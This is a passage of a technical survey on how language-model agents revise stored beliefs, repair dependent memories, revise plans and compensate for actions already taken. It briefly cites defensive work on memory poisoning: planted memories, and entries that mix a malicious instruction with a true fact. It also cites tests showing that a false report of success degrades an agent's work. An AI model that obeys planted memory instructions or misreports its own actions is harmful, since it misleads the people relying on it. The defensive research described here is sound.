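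Rerunning the model with one record removed at a time would show some of what influenced it, but twenty records would require twenty extra calls. This method would also fail in the same way as Spohn's definition of a reason, because a model that reached b3 after reading b1, b2 and the audit may still reach it without any one of them. Testing every combination of twenty records would take more than a million runs.

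An approach that takes less work is to keep both kinds of link but treat them differently. The survey allows for "candidate" links, which show that a record's content may have contributed to a conclusion but has not been established as support for it. An agent could treat whatever the model read but did not cite in a similar way. It would withdraw a conclusion that lost a cited premise, unless another justification remained, but would only list the conclusion for review if it lost an uncited record. If the forum post turned out to be fake, the agent would keep using b3 for routine questions, but it would have to decide whether the certificate and the delivery time were enough before it cancelled the backup supplier.

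## What should replace the beliefs that lost their support?

Once an agent knows which beliefs a retraction may have affected, it can delete each one, hide it, mark it for checking, keep it as history, or build a replacement from the remaining evidence. The right choice depends on why the support failed and whether the belief is still needed.

| Choice | What the agent does | When it is right | Example |
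|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Erases the text | The content itself has to go | A user asks the agent to erase their data |
| Hide | Stores the record but leaves it out of searches | No support remains, but some may return | b1, after the magazine retracts its article |
| Mark for checking | Shows the record with a warning, or checks it before use | The support is in doubt and a check takes little work | b3, after the delivery time changes |
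| Keep as history | Uses the record only for questions about the past | The record was true and went out of date | The certificate that expired in February |
| Rebuild | Writes a new version from the surviving evidence | Something needs the record and enough evidence remains | A summary that mentions the certificate among other things |

Deletion is the hardest choice to undo, and it often removes too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests how well agents recover after an attacker has planted a memory. In about 30% of the cases where the planting had succeeded, the repair removed the planted content but also lost harmless memories the agent should have kept. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, describes single entries that combine a malicious instruction with a true fact. No automatic procedure could remove the instruction without destroying the fact, so the recovery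 tool hides such entries until a person reviews them. The choice can also depend on the type of record. *MemTX* (2026) revokes beliefs but only quarantines summaries, so that the agent can rebuild them from surviving sources.

### Four states instead of two

A justification-based TMS has only "in" and "out". In PACMI, Wang and colleagues use four states, which raise or lower a record's rank in searches. These are the adjustments for questions about the present:

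| State | Meaning | Adjustment to search score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The record supports current reasoning | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Something it depends on has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | It is mainly useful for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced its value | −0.22 |

For questions about the past, PACMI favours the last two states instead.

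When new evidence arrives, PACMI uses a language model to compare it with up to six older records. If the evidence updates a record, PACMI marks that record as superseded and follows the stored links forward from it. A record reached by a "supports" link becomes "needs verification", and one reached by a "used by" link becomes "historical only". If several paths lead to the same record, that record takes the state furthest from active.

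Suppose the supplier writes that delivery takes twenty days. PACMI would mark b2 as superseded, b3 as needing verification, and the plan to cancel the backup supplier as historical only. Suspending the plan makes sense while b3 is in doubt. But these rules depend only on the support that failed, so b3 gets the same state whether or not the site audit also supports it.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of its advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, its errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact rose from 3 to 50.

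Propagation along links made less difference. Removing it raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Propagation had little chance to help in this test, because each case had only six old records and the model usually saw five entries at once, which included the new evidence 98.7% of the time. The researchers also supplied the links by annotation, and every case had the same chain of two links. The results therefore don't show how well PACMI would work in a large memory, or with links that a language model had extracted.

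The case for keeping history is stronger. A baseline that overwrote old records answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

### Withdraw first, then rebuild

Changing a record's state isn't enough when its text is partly wrong. After the article's retraction, for example, the agent would have to rewrite its one-sentence summary of the supplier without the claim about certification. MEMOREPAIR, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, sets out a procedure for this:

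1. **Withdraw.** Take the failed records and their whole cascade out of use before repairing anything.
2. **Choose a method for each dependant.** Rerun calculations that can be repeated exactly. Have a language model rewrite summaries and procedures from the surviving records. Retrain skills stored in a model's weights. If too little evidence survives for any of these, leave the record withdrawn.
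3. **Select** the repairs that are worth their cost.
4. **Repair** the selected records in order, starting with those that others need.
5. **Republish** a new version only if it passes validation and every repaired record it needs has passed too.

Validation depends on the type of record. For example, a recalculated result must match a rerun, and a procedure that calls software tools must work in a test environment.

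When the magazine retracts its article, MEMOREPAIR withdraws b1, b3 and the plan together. It can't rebuild b1, but it can rebuild b3 from the audit and then the plan from b3. A justification-based TMS gets the same result by relabelling, without calling a language model. MEMOREPAIR's extra work is more worthwhile for summaries and procedures, whose wording has to change.

Withdrawing everything first makes useful records unavailable for a while. In an experiment that skipped this step, repairs took about half as long. But every affected record stayed in use until the repairs finished, so an agent could have cancelled the backup supplier in the meantime.

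### Choosing which repairs are worth their cost

Each candidate for repair has a value *w* and a cost *c*. A number λ sets how much the agent cares about cost. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the agent repairs record *i* and 0 if it doesn't. MEMOREPAIR chooses the repairs that maximise

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* − λ Σ *c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*

under two conditions. It can't select a repair that is impossible to carry out, and if repairing record *i* requires a new version of record *j*, then *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>j</sub>*, so it can't select *i* without *j*.

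Suppose λ is 0.5. A summary has a value of 2 and would take 5 units of effort to repair. A template for supplier reports has a value of 6 and would take 4 units, but the agent can rebuild it only from the repaired summary.

| Repairs | Value minus 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Summary only | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Template only | Not allowed |
| Both | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 |

The agent should repair the summary because the template depends on it, even though the summary isn't worth repairing for its own sake. If the agent judged each record separately, it would reject the summary and lose the template as well.

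Several records together can also make a prerequisite worth repairing when none of them would alone. Suppose that two cached reports, instead of the template, need the summary, and each report has a value of 1.3 and a cost of 2. Repairing one report gains 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 lost by repairing the summary. Repairing both gains 0.6, so repairing all three records gives a net gain of 0.1. With 40 candidates there are about a trillion combinations, too many to try one by one.

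Zhao and colleagues avoid this by turning the choice into a *minimum cut* problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. Picture a network of pipes between a start and a finish:

- A pipe runs from the start to each record that is worth repairing for its own sake. Its capacity is the net gain, which is 6 − 2 = 4 for the template.
- A pipe runs to the finish from each record that isn't. Its capacity is the net loss, which is 0.5 for the summary.
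- A pipe too large to cut runs from each record to every record it needs, here from the template to the summary.

The task is to separate the start from the finish by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. Cutting the template's pipe gives up a gain of 4, while cutting the summary's pipe incurs a loss of only 0.5, so the summary's pipe is the smaller cut. Both records stay connected to the start, so the agent repairs both, for a net gain of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

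The quality of the answer depends on the values and costs, which someone has to set. A strict limit on total cost would make the problem much harder by turning it into a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is always fast.

### What MEMOREPAIR recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure with λ = 0.3 on ToolBench, a set of software-tool tasks, and on MemoryArena, which has longer tasks that rely on memory. They simulated deletions, corrections and migrations (changes to a tool's interface). The table shows the percentage of repairable candidates that returned to use and MEMOREPAIR's cost as a share of the cost of attempting every possible repair.

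| Test and event | Returned after every possible repair | Returned with MEMOREPAIR | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

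MEMOREPAIR recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of what the full effort recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even the full effort left more than half of the candidates out of use. After deletions in MemoryArena, almost none returned to use, because most needed the deleted record as an input.

The researchers also ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, through the same events. Afterwards, searches could still return between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions used invalid information. With MEMOREPAIR, both figures were zero.

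That zero depends on the researchers having given MEMOREPAIR a complete record of which items each item came from. With such a record, any method that withdraws everything reachable through the links will leave nothing exposed, even if it repairs nothing. When the researchers removed 0.5% of the links at random, 8.6% of the affected records stayed in use. Removing 1% left 17.7% in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. These figures are close to what the earlier formula for missed links gives for chains of 19 links.

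The effect on the agents' work is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues calculated their task score from how many of the records used in each task were missing or outdated, not from whether an agent completed the task.

### Many dependants are still right

A record in the cascade may still be correct, and rebuilding it is then wasted work. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated an assistant that monitors a supply chain. The assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions using rules such as "at least two of these four conditions hold". After the researchers corrected a fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of it were wrong.

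On questions where an outdated conclusion was available, removing it raised the assistant's accuracy from 90.7% to 99.6%. But MEMOREPAIR's selector, run with its usual λ, selected all 2,659 candidates in this simulation for rebuilding. Chae and colleagues also criticise MEMOREPAIR's measure of exposure, which counts leaving a correct conclusion in use as a failure.

They propose recording a *certificate* for each conclusion, a set of inputs that is enough to establish it whatever the other inputs turn out to be. The audit is a certificate for b3, and so are b1 and b2 together. If the agent has recorded the audit as b3's certificate, it can leave b3 unchanged when the magazine retracts its article. If the audit fails, the agent must derive b3 again from all its inputs, including those outside the certificate. A certificate is much like the "current support" that a justification-based TMS stores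 for each belief.

The researchers prove that this keeps every conclusion consistent with the current facts if the dependencies stay fixed, the agent works out each conclusion correctly, the recorded links include a certificate, and each rebuild uses all the inputs.

A language model was good at recording certificates. When asked which records supported each conclusion, it left out so many links that a search along the rest reached only about half of the downstream records in the longest chains. But the search reached 95% to 100% of the records that needed repair, compared with about two thirds when the same number of links was chosen at random. The effect of missing links therefore depends on which ones are missing, and a missing link to an unnecessary input does no harm. With the model's links or with minimal certificates, the assistant made 44% to 57% fewer rebuilds than with complete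 links and was almost as accurate.

One model used about 100,000 tokens per simulation to identify the links but saved only about 2,500 tokens of rebuilding, because each rebuild was a short yes-or-no answer. Identifying the links would be more worthwhile if each rebuild required a site visit. A second test with chains of look-ups also left little to save. Each answer depended entirely on the one before, so 94% to 100% of the dependants changed.

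A looser test of remaining support can leave false conclusions in use. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an affected step if at least one unaffected record supports it. Under that rule, the email alone would keep b3. The method corrected the failed answer in 85.3% of 150 cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair, and it used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the same failure came back more often when the agent used the repaired memory again (26.6% against 12.1%). The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between repairing selected steps and recomputing more broadly.

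### A rebuilt belief can be wrong

Build systems track which files each part of a program depends on and rebuild only the parts affected by a change. Once the system detects a change, rebuilding is routine because the same inputs and instructions produce the same result. But when a language model rebuilds a belief, it can have the right inputs and still get the wrong answer.

In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately. They simulated a year of one person's emails, calendar entries and other records. A memory had to derive 48 items from these records, six of them using the person's own definitions. For example, the person might define an "important contact" as anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

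The researchers then changed half of the definitions. One memory detected none of the changes, and 7.5% of its values for the changed items were right. Another detected nearly every change and used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to rederive the values, but only 6.7% were right. Despite similar scores, the first memory needs better detection, while the second needs better repair.

Accuracy on the changed items depends on both:

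accuracy = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of changes that the memory misses, *r* is the share of rebuilt items that are right, and *a* is the share of the other changed items that are right anyway. Compared with no detection, perfect detection therefore changes the share of changed items that are right by *r* − *a*. In this example, that is 6.7 − 7.5 = −0.8 percentage points, a slight decrease. When a program calculated the values exactly, *r* rose to 100% and *a* to 61.8%, so perfect detection raised the share by about 38 percentage points.

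The open models had trouble mainly with calculations over many records. After an ordinary change to the records, Qwen rebuilt 89.1% of the changed facts it could read from a record, but only 16.3% of the changed items that depended on a definition. None of the four open models tested rebuilt more than 25% of the definition items correctly after any kind of change.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much better, getting 91.8% right when it saw every relevant record, though one item could take up to 44,357 tokens. With the usual limited selection of records, it got 50.0% right. Better models will therefore solve part of the problem, but the memory still has to supply the right records.

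The model can also write one program for each definition, and the memory can rerun it after every change, much like a build system. After ordinary changes, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the changed definition items by 57.4 percentage points. The programs did worse than the model on simple facts after a deletion, mostly because they returned values from records that no longer existed. An agent should therefore check that a record still exists before accepting a program's answer.

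Xu and colleagues also found a weakness that affects any system based on justifications. When the memory monitored only the groups of records that the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the changes after ordinary updates and 32.4% after a redefinition. In most of these cases, a new record had become relevant. For example, one more meeting can make someone an important contact, but the model couldn't have cited that meeting in its earlier calculation because it hadn't happened yet.

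The purchasing agent would have the same problem if it concluded that all its suppliers were certified and then took on a new one. Every record behind the conclusion would still be valid, but the conclusion might be false. The agent could instead link the conclusion to its whole list of suppliers, so that any addition prompts a check, but this can cause a lot of extra work. When Xu and colleagues made each item depend on everything in its source, such as the entire calendar, the memory missed almost no changes but also rebuilt more than 99% of the items that hadn't changed.

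### Repairs that fail or remain unfinished

An agent may run out of time before it completes a repair, or a new version may fail its check. If another source then changes, the agent could turn to that change and forget the earlier problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, prevent this by carrying failed checks forward. The records that the agent may edit at step *t* are

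*S<sub>t</sub>* = Desc\*(*C<sub>t</sub>* ∪ *D<sub>t−1</sub>*) ∩ *V*<sub>artifact</sub>

*C<sub>t</sub>* contains the sources that just changed, and *D<sub>t−1</sub>* contains the records that failed their checks last time. Desc\* adds everything downstream of them. The last term limits the result to records the agent maintains, so the agent can't rewrite its sources.

Suppose the agent tries to rewrite b3 after the audit's retraction, but the new version fails its check. A week later, an unrelated supplier changes its prices. The agent would otherwise review only what depends on the prices, but this rule also sends it back to b3 and the plan. Lin and colleagues prove that if the agent edits only records in *S<sub>t</sub>*, every record outside it still passes its check. The proof assumes that the agent has recorded every dependency and every failed check.

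The rule had mixed results. The researchers gave two models six sets of linked projects, three times each, and changed the sources twice. GLM-5.3-Flash ended with no errors whether or not it carried failed checks forward, but carrying them forward reduced its calls from 39 to 36. With the rule, DeepSeek Flash's average share of wrong items rose from 5.6% to 8.3%. In one set of projects, it made a downstream record agree with an upstream record that was wrong. Failed checks fell from three to two, but wrong items rose from four to six.

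A stricter rule for accepting changes can prevent this. Under *ancestral acceptance*, the agent saves a new version only if it passes its own check and the new versions of all the records it depends on, directly or indirectly, pass theirs. MEMOREPAIR applies a similar condition before it republishes a record. Lin and colleagues replayed 130 of DeepSeek's proposed revisions under four rules:

| Rule for saving changes | Revisions that added errors | Revisions that reduced errors |
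|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 13 | Not given |
| Check each record against the inputs already saved | 5 | Not given |
| Save all changes only if every one passes | 0 | 48 |
| Ancestral acceptance | 0 | 67 |

Ancestral acceptance can also block good changes. GLM's revisions added no errors under any rule, and blocking some of them raised its average share of wrong items from 1.3% to 1.8%. These experiments used exact checks, but a language model would usually have to check an agent's summaries, and it could make mistakes.

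### Restoring an earlier state

An agent can return its whole memory to a saved state instead of repairing records one by one. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every version of every record and a map of which versions are current. The system saves this map before an update. If the update damages the memory, the system restores the saved map, marks the displaced versions as rolled back, and reopens the database to confirm that the repair has lasted.

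This works even if nobody knows which records the fault changed. Cui and colleagues introduced faults into 68 stored conversation histories. In the hardest setting, MemTxn restored the full map in all 272 tests. A method that restored only the record the agent had meant to change failed all 136 tests in which the damage had spread beyond that record.

However, restoring an earlier map also discards every valid change made since the agent saved it. Suppose the agent reads the trade article in January, receives the email and the audit in February, and learns of the retraction in June. Restoring the map from before the article would also remove the email, the audit and everything else the agent had learned in those five months. The discarded versions would still be in storage, but the agent would have to work out which ones to bring back.

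*EvoUndo* (2026) measures this loss in agents that modify their own harness, the software and settings around the language model. The task was to undo one change while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases. Saving only the values the first change altered worked in all 300 cases when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part.

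A saved state can also contain errors. MemTxn checks whether the wording of an update matches the source it cites, not whether the source is true, so it would have accepted a note that accurately recorded the article's false claim. Its tests don't cover repeated faults or several updates at once. Restoring a snapshot is therefore a good response to a failed write that the agent notices immediately. If a source is discredited months later, the agent needs recorded justifications to separate the beliefs that depended on it from everything else learned since.

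## What happens to plans and to actions already taken?

Relabelling and rebuilding records changes only the agent's memory. A plan also depends on the agent's goals, and once the agent has carried it out, a retraction doesn't undo its effects in the outside world.

### What a plan depends on

An agent should follow a plan only if it still has the goal, the steps will work, and no better option exists. Suppose the purchasing agent plans to cancel the backup supplier to save its fee of $5,000 a month. After both the article and the audit are retracted, the agent still has the goal of saving the money, and a letter would still end the contract. Only the third condition is in doubt. The agent judged cancelling better than keeping the backup because it believed the main supplier could fill the March order (b3), and it no longer has a reason to believe that.

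The agent should therefore compare its options again, but it needn't give up the goal. Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, built this distinction into a program that used a reason maintenance system and represented beliefs, desires and intentions in a single language. A desire is for some condition to hold, however it comes about, while an intention commits the program to acting. The purchasing agent could drop its intention to cancel but keep its desire to save money, and ask the backup supplier for a lower fee instead. Plans in Doyle's design also listed beliefs for the program to assume while carrying out the plan.

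Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, required a planner to record a reason for every decision. They allowed four kinds:

- **Dominance:** the alternatives are worse.
- **Feasibility:** the plan wouldn't work otherwise.
- **Completeness:** the plan would otherwise lack a necessary detail, such as a shipment's destination.
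- **Default:** the decision follows from some feature of the situation, without an explicit argument that it is best.

The cancellation rests on b3 through a dominance reason, so losing b3 tells the agent which comparison to repeat.

### When a plan is worth revising

A plan can be worth keeping even after one of the reasons for it no longer holds. Doyle and Wellman argued that an agent should revise part of a plan only if the expected gain outweighs the effort of finding and changing the affected steps. The agent should also consider leaving the plan alone or making a new one.

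Suppose that missing the March order would cost the company $100,000, three more months of the backup contract would cost $15,000, and a new audit would cost $2,000. The best choice depends on how likely the main supplier is to fail:

| Option | Expected cost if the risk is 10% | Expected cost if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the backup now | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Keep the backup | $15,000 | $15,000 |
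| Repeat the audit, then decide | $3,500 | $2,150 |

These figures assume that the new audit is reliable and immediate. If the risk is 10%, the agent should get the audit first. If it is 1%, the agent should go ahead with the cancellation, even though b3 is labeled out. The label is correct in both cases, but the decision also depends on the probability, which the label doesn't provide.

If the only change is a tighter constraint, the best plan remains the best as long as it still satisfies that constraint, so the agent doesn't need to compare plans again. For example, a lower spending limit doesn't matter if the plan is already within it. Losing b3 is different because it changes the plan's expected cost.

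Doyle and Wellman also proposed checking a plan's support just before using the plan, and only if acting without support would be risky enough. In their example, a plan calls for shipping parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and then flying them to Detroit. If the San Diego parts are late, the planner can send similar parts from San Francisco. The Los Angeles staff need correct shipping orders only when the parts arrive, so telling them about every change in advance would waste their time. The purchasing agent could likewise ignore changes to its sources until it was about to send the cancellation letter, as long as it always made the final check.

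The proposed system could ignore recorded reasons, so missing or incorrect reasons would disrupt it less than they would disrupt a classical truth maintenance system (TMS). However, it could also keep using unsupported beliefs. *Toward Rational Planning and Replanning* (Doyle, 1996) describes a later version that used an artificial market to divide computing effort among revision tasks.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

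Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they want, and what they have decided to do. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the design to language-model agents. The agent's memory holds its beliefs, and the agent keeps an intention until new evidence, a failed precondition or excessive risk triggers reconsideration. The agent becomes unstable if it reconsiders too often and slow to respond if it does so too rarely. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the instability with Bobby, a household robot that never brings the beer it was asked for because it abandons each task when someone gives it another.

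Their theory treats an action's preconditions as assumptions, so an agent may intend the action as long as it doesn't believe they are false. If b3 is a precondition of the cancellation, the plan survives the loss of both sources, because the agent neither believes nor disbelieves b3. In TMS terms, the plan has "the main supplier can't fill the order" in its out-list, rather than b3 in its in-list. This weaker requirement suits a step that the agent can easily reverse, such as reserving a delivery slot, but a cancellation should require the agent to believe b3.

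Beliefs can also depend on plans. Bobby expects to be able to cook because he intends to buy food, so if he drops that intention, he must also drop the expectation and anything he has planned around it. van Zee and colleagues give AGM-style postulates for revising beliefs and intentions together. If the purchasing agent has already allocated the saved fee to new equipment, withdrawing the cancellation should also withdraw that allocation.

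Sometimes a rule the agent used is at fault. *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* (Jensen and Villadsen, 2015) extends Jason, a programming platform for BDI agents, to handle this. A "plan" in Jason is a rule for responding to an event, and some of these rules add new beliefs. Each new belief's justification lists both the rule that added it and the beliefs that rule used. Suppose the main supplier is certified and delivers in ten days but still can't fill the order. The agent can then give up the rule that led to b3 and keep both facts.

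To give up a belief, the program works as follows:

1. Remove every justification that uses the belief, and give up any dependant that has no justification left.
2. For each justification of the belief itself, give up the least preferred item in it, so that the agent can't derive the belief again.
3. Remove the belief.

The suggested order of preference puts the agent's own observations first, then its notes, its built-in plans, and messages from other agents. Skipping the withdrawal of dependants in step 1 gives AGM-style revision instead. Step 1 doesn't guard against beliefs that support each other.

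### Undoing what the agent has done

Suppose the agent has already sent the cancellation letter when the auditors retract their report. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that an agent can always roll back its own context, but can roll back the world only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None needed |
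| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | None, or none at an acceptable cost |

*Compensation* means taking a further action that makes the result acceptable without restoring the original state. The idea comes from database "sagas" of the 1980s, which split a long transaction into smaller ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that each smaller transaction has its own compensating operation. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system applies this to agents by writing the compensating actions when it builds a workflow, then running them in reverse order after a failure.

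*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of that state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The cancellation fails the last two. The backup supplier has read the letter, may have sold its capacity to someone else, and must agree to any new contract. In the paper's file tests, restoring a saved copy also erased later edits, as restoring a memory snapshot does.

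An agent can tell which actions need compensation only if it has linked them to its beliefs. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The alternative is to roll back by time, as Zhai and colleagues do. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with a user's new instructions, then undoes or compensates for everything from that point on. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, it matched the quality of a full restart while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. But like restoring a memory snapshot, it also discards unrelated later work.

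The agent must not erase the action from its memory along with the belief. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid. They changed the agent's history but left the grid alone, and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue the task. The score was the share of the next few entries that ended up correct:

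| History shown to the model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Error plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Error plus a truthful note giving the right value | 66% |
| Error rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value, but only the truthful note included the fact that the grid was still wrong. The two versions also differed in who appeared to be speaking, so honesty may not explain the whole gap. In a second test, which used everyday apps, a false report that a database change had succeeded cut task success from 45% to 28%. The purchasing agent should therefore withdraw b3 but keep a record that it sent the letter, and note there that the reason for sending it no longer holds.

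### Recording an observation is not committing a belief

An agent can avoid some of these repairs by checking its beliefs before it acts on them. *MemTX*, a protocol from July 2026, separates recording an observation from committing it as a belief that others can rely on. (It is unrelated to the similarly named MemTxn, which restores saved states.) Each record is in one of eight states:

| State | Meaning |
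|---|---|
| Raw | Newly recorded |
| Tentative | A draft, normally hidden from other agents |
| Validated | Has passed validation |
| Committed | Available as a belief |
| Action-safe | Committed in a transaction meant to affect the outside world |
| Quarantined | Failed a check or lost its support, and may return after review or rebuilding |
| Superseded | Displaced by a newer value |
| Revoked | Permanently withdrawn |

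Agents write drafts inside a transaction, which starts with a snapshot of the records visible at that moment. Each transaction has one of four risk tiers, from low to "external action". The tier determines which of five reading levels applies. The strictest level shows only action-safe records. The software around the agent sets the tier, so a compromised agent can't lower it.

Before committing a draft, MemTX runs four checks in order:

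1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the record holds.
3. **Conflict.** If another value for the same fact was committed after the transaction began, the draft is out of date and MemTX rejects it. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also blocks drafts derived from revoked records, and drafts that would expose private information.
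4. **Dependencies.** None of the records behind the draft, at any distance, may be awaiting revocation.

A separate gate controls irreversible tool calls, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. It blocks a call while any tentative record outside the snapshot, including the agent's own drafts, is still undecided. In an external-action transaction, it also blocks the call unless the snapshot contains at least one action-safe record. The agent receives the reason for the block and can retry after resolving the problem.

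When the agent retracts a record, MemTX follows the stored links to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries. It also marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones as "leaked", meaning the mistaken belief has already had effects outside memory.

Unlike a TMS, this repair does not check for alternative support, so retracting the article would revoke b3 and the plan even though the audit also supports b3. Revocation is permanent, so the agent would have to write b3 again.

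### How MemTX performed

The researchers wrote 90 test cases covering six kinds of failure, such as acting on another agent's draft. Sixty were traps, and 30 were controls in which the agent had to complete a legitimate task, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. A harder set of 56 cases, with 40 traps and 16 controls, combined several failures. The researchers compared MemTX with eight alternatives: their own versions of five published systems, and three of those systems with one MemTX feature added.

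Another test measured harm by counting how many of 24 refund episodes included an irreversible action that an agent took based on a wrong value. With MemTX, there were no such episodes for any of the five models.

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX / best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX / best alternative | Harm: lowest among alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% / 82.2% | 87.5% / 67.9% | 25% |
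| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% / 67.8% | 51.8% / 44.6% | 12.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% / 83.3% | 89.3% / 73.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% / 81.1% | 91.1% / 67.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 77.8% | 92.9% / 76.8% | 25% |

With GPT-5.5, the difference on the 90 cases was not statistically significant, but the alternative that scored slightly higher caused harm in a quarter of the refund episodes. The checks were therefore still needed with a more capable model. The researchers designed the cases around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent, so the scores don't show how much it would help in ordinary use.

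Removing any one of the conflict check, the permission rules or the cascade lowered task success by about eleven percentage points on the 90 cases. Treating every type of record the same during repair made no difference to task success. The benefit of distinguishing the types was the log of compensated and leaked actions, which these scores don't measure.

MemTX did not prevent two kinds of failure. In one, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. Every system failed every such case with every model. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated draft, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. The newer value was now part of the snapshot, so the draft no longer counted as late, and a source with enough authority could overwrite the correct value.

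### What the checked guarantee covers

The researchers also had a program explore 5,530,160 states of the protocol, and it found no violation of three rules:

- An irreversible call goes ahead only when the gate's conditions hold.
- After a retraction, nothing derived from the retracted record remains active, and every affected action has an entry in the log.
- No committed or action-safe record has a revoked record behind it.

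The search covered up to four records and three simultaneous transactions, to a depth of ten steps, with only two risk tiers and two types of record. Another 10,000 random runs covered all the tiers and types. The checking exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction left some dependants active, but it doesn't prove that the rules hold in a memory with thousands of records.

The rules are also weaker than they seem. The gate requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot, but that record doesn't have to support the action. An action-safe record of the company's postal address would let the agent cancel the backup supplier based on b3, even though b3 is unsupported. The tests with language models didn't use this requirement because they ran only low- and medium-risk transactions. Their results depend on the first half of the gate, which checks for unfinished drafts.

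MemTX can repair only what it can trace through recorded dependencies, and it marks an action "compensated" once it has logged the need for a remedy, even if nobody has carried the remedy out. It also gives each tool a fixed label of reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be reversible only until it settles. Waghmare and Sufi instead rate each call by its arguments, and they treat a file edit as exactly reversible only if the system confirmed before the edit that a copy had been saved.

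### Waiting for firmer support

A strict gate can also stop an agent from doing its work. The researchers measured this by applying the external-action tier, which requires an action-safe record, to a "new" memory that had no such records yet and a "mature" one that did.

| Where the strict tier applied | New memory, 90 cases | New memory, 56 harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Up to 8 fewer successes | 13 to 17 fewer |
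| Only tasks that called for an irreversible action | Up to 4 fewer | Up to 3 more with the four stronger models, 6 fewer with the weakest |

With a mature memory, the strict tier made little difference for the four stronger models. Most of the problems it caused therefore came from applying it before the agent had any fully checked beliefs, and to tasks that didn't need it. In scripted tests without a language model, raising the confidence threshold above 0.6 didn't help and blocked more legitimate work, while lowering it to 0.3 changed no safety measure. The test cases included many records with a confidence of exactly 0.6, so that threshold may not suit other memories.

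The gate could cause longer delays in a busy company. Any unfinished draft outside the snapshot blocks every irreversible call, so a colleague's note about office furniture could hold up the cancellation. The tests involved at most three agents, so they provide little evidence about such delays. An agent with recorded justifications could check only the beliefs that support the cancellation. This would avoid the delay and also stop the postal address from counting as support.

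Waiting for the audit also costs money. In the earlier calculation, with a 10% risk that the main supplier fails, repeating the audit had an expected cost of $3,500. If the audit takes a month, the company pays the backup supplier for that month whatever the result, and the expected cost rises to $8,000, still less than the $10,000 for cancelling immediately. If it takes two months, the expected cost rises to $12,500, and the agent should cancel on the weaker evidence. Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't reduce the cost of undoing an action, but more reversible tools can. For example, if the company could suspend the backup contract and resume it on request, the agent could start saving the fee before the audit was finished, without cancelling the contract.

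## Does the language model itself let go of a withdrawn conclusion?

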